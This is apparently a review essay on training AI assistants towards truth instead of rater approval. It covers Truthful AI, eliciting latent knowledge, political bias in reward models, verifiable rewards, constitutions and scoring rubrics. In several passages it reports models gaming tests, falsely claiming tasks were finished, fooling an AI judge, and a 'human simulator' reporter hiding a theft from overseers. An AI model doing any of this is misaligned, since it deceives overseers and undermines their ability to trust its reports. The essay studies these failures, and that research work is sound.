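AI help that works in a one-hour session may work less well after months of use. Mitchell and colleagues review studies in which people who rely on automation lose practice at the skills they need to catch its mistakes. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading an AI's actions closely after approving a long series of them. If developers then train on those approvals, the next model may learn the mistakes that people missed. The paper is a position piece, and much of its evidence comes from work other than rating, but its advice would be easy to try with raters. It recommends rotating people between tasks and having them keep practising their skills. A developer could do some of this by having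 raters judge a share of the answers without AI help, including some with known errors, and tracking how many of those errors they still catch.

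## Training towards truth instead of approval

Screening raters, giving them an AI critic and reweighting their choices can all make ratings more accurate, but the assistant still learns to earn a high rating. A developer could instead train it towards another target, most obviously truth. But truth leaves more questions open than one might expect, and the methods of training towards it reintroduce human judgement at other points.

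### One question and four targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and values, meaning what the person or society believes the AI morally ought to do. A rating is a stated preference, which is close to a revealed one, and an informed preference is roughly a considered one. Truth isn't on the list, probably because Gabriel asks what an AI should do, and truth only limits what it may assert.

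Suppose a man who has cut down from twenty cigarettes a day to one asks an assistant whether one a day is safe.

| Target | The answer it favours |
|---|---|
| Stated preference | He needn't worry about one a day, and cutting down was a real achievement |
| Considered preference | The size of the risk, given once and without a lecture, if on reflection he would keep the cigarette |
| Interests | Whatever is most likely to make him stop, perhaps with the risk exaggerated |
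| Truth | No, because one a day carries much more than a twentieth of the heart risk of twenty |

Gabriel has three objections to following revealed preferences. People want things that harm them, as the experiments on personal advice suggested. They also have preferences about how other people should live, which an AI shouldn't automatically satisfy. Finally, their preferences adapt to what they have, and Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that someone with few opportunities may come to accept deprivation that others would not.

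Considered preferences are what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. A developer has to infer them, which requires assumptions about how the person's choices go wrong. Full information also doesn't guarantee a prudent choice, since a smoker may understand the risk perfectly and still want a cigarette. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that there may be no single considered preference to find. The smoker might come to find smoking disgusting if he quits or treasure it if he continues, and he could be equally well informed in either case.

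According to Gabriel, people agree fairly widely about a person's basic interests, which include health, education, relationships and autonomy. But these can conflict. Lying to the smoker might improve his health while reducing his autonomy, and the target doesn't specify how to trade one against the other. It also doesn't specify what the AI owes to anyone else. A person isn't entitled to steal just because stealing is in their interest.

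A requirement to be truthful rules out answers that falsely reassure people about a risk or exaggerate it. It doesn't determine how gently an assistant should describe the risk, or whether it should mention that stopping the activity altogether would help. An assistant could also meet the requirement fully by never asserting anything.

Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that he defines values too vaguely to build on, and proposes asking people which criteria they used in choices that mattered to them.

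### What a rater is asked

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the usual description of RLHF is mistaken. Hired raters mostly follow instructions to judge how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, so their ratings are evidence about a standard, not about what they want for themselves. For a general-purpose assistant, the paper proposes the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what you want, leaves hard choices to you, gives your deeper values more weight than a passing request, and won't harm others on your behalf.

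Asking raters which answer is more accurate partly settles whether their liking for long answers is a preference or a mistake. If two answers are equally accurate, any systematic preference for the longer one is an error, even if the rater likes detail. Someone still has to establish that the answers are equally accurate.

The wording of a question can change what a model is trained towards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a model that wrote copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but many of them might say no if asked whether such a model should exist. A developer who took the first answer as approval of the model would be misreading it.

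The account fits hired raters better than ChatGPT users clicking a thumbs-up. Users get no standard to apply, and the developer can't tell whether a click means "this was accurate" or "this made me feel better". The account also doesn't specify what the standard should contain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate it and don't claim to have a definitive version.

There is still a good case for training on ordinary preferences, because some requests, such as a wedding toast or a name for a cat, have no correct answer to check against. Even when an answer includes facts, its length, order and tone are partly matters of taste, and the person asking usually knows their own taste best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a learned reward for bounded tasks such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people can weigh cost against comfort fairly easily.

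Training towards truth also requires someone to decide what counts as true. Whoever writes and enforces the standard makes that decision, whereas ratings spread it, rather badly, over thousands of people.

### A standard for truthful AI

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, take that problem seriously and still favour a standard. They separate truthfulness from honesty:

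$$\text{truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow S \text{ is true} \qquad\quad \text{honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

Checking whether an AI is honest requires finding out what it believes, and it may be unclear whether a given system has beliefs at all. An AI can also come to believe a false statement if training rewards the statement and punishes dishonesty, since believing it satisfies both demands. Evans and colleagues compare a large system of cooperating AIs to a company that misleads its customers through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false.

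Perfect truthfulness is impossible, so "Truthful AI" proposes a ban on "negligent falsehoods". A statement breaks the rule if it was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI of its time could reasonably have recognised this. Telling a smoker that one cigarette is harmless would be negligent if the evidence was readily available, but repeating a scientific claim that everyone accepted until last week would not be. The threshold could vary by subject and rise as AI improves.

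The rule doesn't cover misleading someone with true statements, such as telling the smoker only that one cigarette is better than twenty. For such cases, Evans and colleagues suggest that the user follow up by asking whether a trusted third party would judge the answer misleading. A truthful AI would have to reply truthfully or decline to answer.

"Truthful AI" proposes that some bodies certify AI systems before release and others rule on disputed statements afterwards. The main risk it identifies is that a government or interest group could capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. A milder risk is that they could entrench today's mistakes. The paper therefore recommends rules that target only flagrant falsehoods, let AI systems propose unconventional theories, and give past rulings little weight. These precautions seem sensible, though a more tolerant standard can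 do less about contested questions, where people may most want help.

*Truthful AI* suggests training on carefully chosen text and using reinforcement learning in which people judge whether answers are true. The second method is still RLHF. Asking raters to judge truth rather than approval should reduce flattery, but it can't help when they don't know the answer.

### Learning what a person would believe

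*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why labels of "true" and "false" might not teach a model to tell the truth. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

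To predict the video correctly in the second case, the AI must in some sense contain the information that the camera will show a fake. The researchers want to extract that information by training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it on simple scenes, where people know what happened, and hope it answers honestly about complicated ones.

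Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator looks up what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer. They agree on simple scenes, but when the thief has taken the diamond and faked the camera's view of it, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

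When training rewards matching human labels, any mistakes in those labels favour the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get ten wrong. The translator matches 990 of the labels, while the simulator matches all 1,000, including the ten errors. If the developer finds and removes the bad labels, both reporters match all the labels that remain, and nobody knows which one training would produce. Perfect labels, like Wentworth's omniscient raters, would no longer favour the wrong result, but they wouldn't rule it out.

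One proposal for making training favor an honest reporter over the simulator is to reward answers that depend more on the AI's internal state, since the simulator needs only the video and the planned actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the events that a viewer would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting what the state represents.

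These counterexamples show that a method could fail. Their inventors were looking for a training method that works even in the worst case, and they don't claim that failure is usual. Burns and colleagues' results give some hope that real training often produces a model closer to the translator than to the simulator, except where human errors are predictable, since a simulator has to predict those errors.

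### A political lean learned from facts

Training a model on true and false statements can also teach it something besides truth. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) at MIT found a case of this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets that covered scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and very obvious truths. MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias* gives the example of a false statement that the Danube is the longest river in Africa.

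The team then had these reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. For example, a statement in favor of heavy government subsidies for health care was paired with one in favor of private markets. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

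Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the training data, but they found very little and removed it before training, so it can't explain much of the lean. The second was style, since false statements and right-leaning ones might share some habit of wording, such as using more negatives. To test this, they trained a very simple model that could only learn short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the dataset of obvious truths but no clear match on the other three. They did not determine the cause.

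Another possibility is that the facts support left-wing positions more often. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, because those aims overlap with left-wing positions. He points out that people on the far right more often reject the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines. His article is a comment piece with no experiment. Harmlessness also can't explain the MIT result, because the models trained on facts weren't trained to be harmless.

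The breakdown by topic also fits his argument poorly. If respect for scientific evidence caused the lean, it should be strong on climate change and weak on questions of value. Fulay and colleagues' regression for the models trained on facts implies a left lean of about 0.23 points on labour unions and only 0.07 on climate change. On the death penalty, the models leaned right by 0.15. (The strong lean on climate came from the reward models trained on human preferences.)

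The political bias seems most likely to come from pretraining. A base model is trained on text in which some political views appear alongside well-supported facts more often than other views do, so training it to score facts higher may also raise its scores for those views. Yoon Kim, an MIT professor who wasn't involved in the research, suggested to MIT News that language models learn entangled representations, so training for one purpose can bring out an unrelated bias.

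*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) shows how far such associations can spread. It compares how models fine-tuned towards the political right or left choose between literal directions. The original model chose starboard (right) over port (left) 47% of the time. The right-trained models chose it 58% to 62% of the time, and the left-trained models 35% to 47%. Choices between east and west, which have no such link with politics, stayed at 50%.

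*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of the pretraining explanation, though it didn't involve politics or true statements. The researchers trained reward models on identical preference data but started from different base models. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and friendship. The pretrained models already differed in the same way, and the difference between the reward models persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data.

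Studies disagree about when political bias appears in training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that training data skewed left and that most base models already took matching positions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left than models without that tuning. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven base models with their chat versions and traced geopolitical bias to post-training. Both sides could be partly right if pretraining creates an association that shows only after tuning, as Itzhak and colleagues found for one psychological bias.

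The evidence on model size is more consistent. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers with the positions of German parties and found the strongest left lean in larger models. This may be because larger models learn more of the associations in their training text.

How far a reward model leans politically also depends on how one measures it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The models agreed most with people from the South with less formal education, a group that a left-leaning model would not be expected to match. Two of the seven seem to be public models that leaned left in the MIT test. GPT-3.5 wrote the MIT statements, so some of that lean may come from how it phrased each side.

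A sharper test would repeat the MIT training with the same facts on base models that had read different text. If the political lean changed with the base model, pretraining would be the cause. The existing result already shows that accurate labels don't guarantee an unbiased reward model. Whether the government should subsidise health care isn't a factual question like where the Danube is, so factual labels don't determine how a model should score it, and the score depends on something else.

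### Checking the answer instead of asking a person

Developers have three main substitutes for a person's rating. The simplest is a verifiable reward, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) writes as

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \text{match}(y, \hat{y}) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ is the known correct one. A program counts as a match if it passes its tests, and a proof does if a proof checker accepts it. No human rater or AI judge with its own biases scores the answer, so a confident tone does not increase the reward.

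People still choose the problems and write the tests. Wen and colleagues trained a coding model with a reward of this kind, and it learned to write wrong programs that passed easy tests. A model may also try to pass the tests without doing the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites the developers' own figures for two models from the first half of 2026 on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Marking only the final answer can also reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

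Verifiable rewards, which replace human raters with an answer key, don't undo biases that a model already has. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measures the proportion of bias in a model after successive stages of training and reports 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after training with verifiable rewards. The verifiable rewards may not have caused the last increase, since any further training might have had the same effect.

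### Written principles and an AI judge

When a question has no answer key, an AI judge can compare answers by applying written principles. The best-known set of such principles is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. It describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models and explains why. Anthropic writes in the accompanying announcement that Claude uses the document to produce training material for future Claude models, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses.

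Those rankings do the job that human raters did for InstructGPT, but a principle can oppose what people tend to like. Under the constitution, Claude should speak frankly and treat users as intelligent adults, so a judge following it should mark flattery down even if most users would give it a thumbs-up. This is close to the ideal of a good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, and they mention the method, constitutional AI, as a step towards it.

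With this method, an AI chooses between two particular answers by interpreting written principles, so a person doesn't have to. The choice still depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the principles. These were Anthropic's staff, with comments from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology, and from earlier Claude models. It also depends on how the AI interprets the principles. "Be frank" doesn't specify how blunt to be with someone who has just lost a parent, so the AI has to rely on what it learned elsewhere, including from people's writing and possibly from older ratings.

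Researchers have found that reward models can favour confident wording, agreement with the user, and whichever option comes first. Christian and colleagues' result suggests that a judge's values also depend on which base model the developer chose. In each of 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models, the Llama model gave "Freedom" more weight relative to "Love" as the greatest thing ever than the Gemma model did, and the gap tended to grow with model size. One-word answers are a crude test, and a judge that reasons about a written principle might do better than a reward model that only produces a score. But the judge in Kenton and colleagues' study wrote out its reasoning, and the model in training still learned to fool it.

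A judge's mistakes could also accumulate, because if Claude misreads a principle when it ranks answers, the next Claude learns from the misreading and may then rank answers itself. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may not live up to the document, and says it also uses evaluations and other safeguards.

### Scoring guides written by experts

A scoring guide, or rubric, gives the judge narrower questions. For each prompt, someone lists what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid, with a weight for each item. An AI judge then marks each item as present or absent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward:

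$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds it in the answer and 0 if not.

Suppose a doctor writes a scoring guide for answers to a question about chest pain. Telling the user to seek urgent care is worth 5 points and listing the warning signs is worth 3. Inventing a drug dose has a weight of −4, so an answer gets 4 points for not inventing one. An answer that recommends urgent care, omits the warning signs and invents nothing scores $(5 + 0 + 4)/12$, or 0.75. A warmer or longer answer gets no extra credit. But an answer that also contains a dangerous claim about diet still scores 0.75, because the doctor didn't think to list it. A blank answer scores $4/12$, or 0.33, because it doesn't invent a dose.

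Scoring guides remove the overall impression, which led Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers to mark irrelevant answers as less factual. They still rely on an expert's judgement of what matters and by how much. Because the expert makes this judgement before seeing the answer, the answer's tone can't influence it, but the expert also can't take unexpected faults into account. The AI judge still decides whether the answer meets each item, and some items, such as "explains the risk clearly", allow nearly all the biases of an ordinary rating.

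*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes some guides that experts write and others that a system extracts from web pages. It also reports that using verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers together with guides for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. An answer key would miss faulty steps in a mathematical argument that reaches the right result, but some guides penalise them.

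### How much human rating remains in 2026

The public evidence doesn't show what share of leading developers' training still depends on human ratings. In its announcement, Anthropic explains how Claude ranks responses but not how many human comparisons the company still uses. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gives users' ratings.

Evidence suggests that developers still train models with both human and AI feedback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by AISI researchers, attributes current models' skill at tasks such as writing to training with human feedback or AI self-critique. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 show that new comparisons for preference training don't have to come from human raters.

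Counting the human ratings collected for a model would understate people's influence on it, because a developer may collect none for its latest model and still use an AI judge trained on a million human ratings.

### Where checking runs out

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear tests of success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because nobody can write down exactly what makes it a bus, but people are good at it, so their ratings are a sound training signal. Ratings fail on fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. The paper's main example is deciding whether a collection of experiments shows that an AI is safe to release.

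None of the three substitutes solves this problem. Nobody can write an answer key, because nobody knows the answer. A constitution can require the judge to weigh the evidence carefully, but the judge still has to decide how much a particular experiment proves. A scoring guide written by experts will leave out whatever they have overlooked.

Scientists have often corrected poor judgement by testing ideas against the world. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, a belief that later experiments and a better theory overturned. The paper argues that AI safety can't rely on this process, because people might discover that a safety assessment was mistaken only after releasing a dangerous AI. Errors in the AI's own research may also be harder to spot than errors in a colleague's. Some will be mistakes that people don't make,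 such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Researchers could train an AI on a related task that people can check, and hope the skill carries over. For example, an AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and then design better ones. But someone would have to judge the new tests to find out whether the skill had carried over, and if people could do that reliably, they could have trained the AI on their judgements directly. The paper therefore recommends practising on problems that only experts can check, so that researchers can see how much a method helps non-experts before relying on it where no expert knows the answer.
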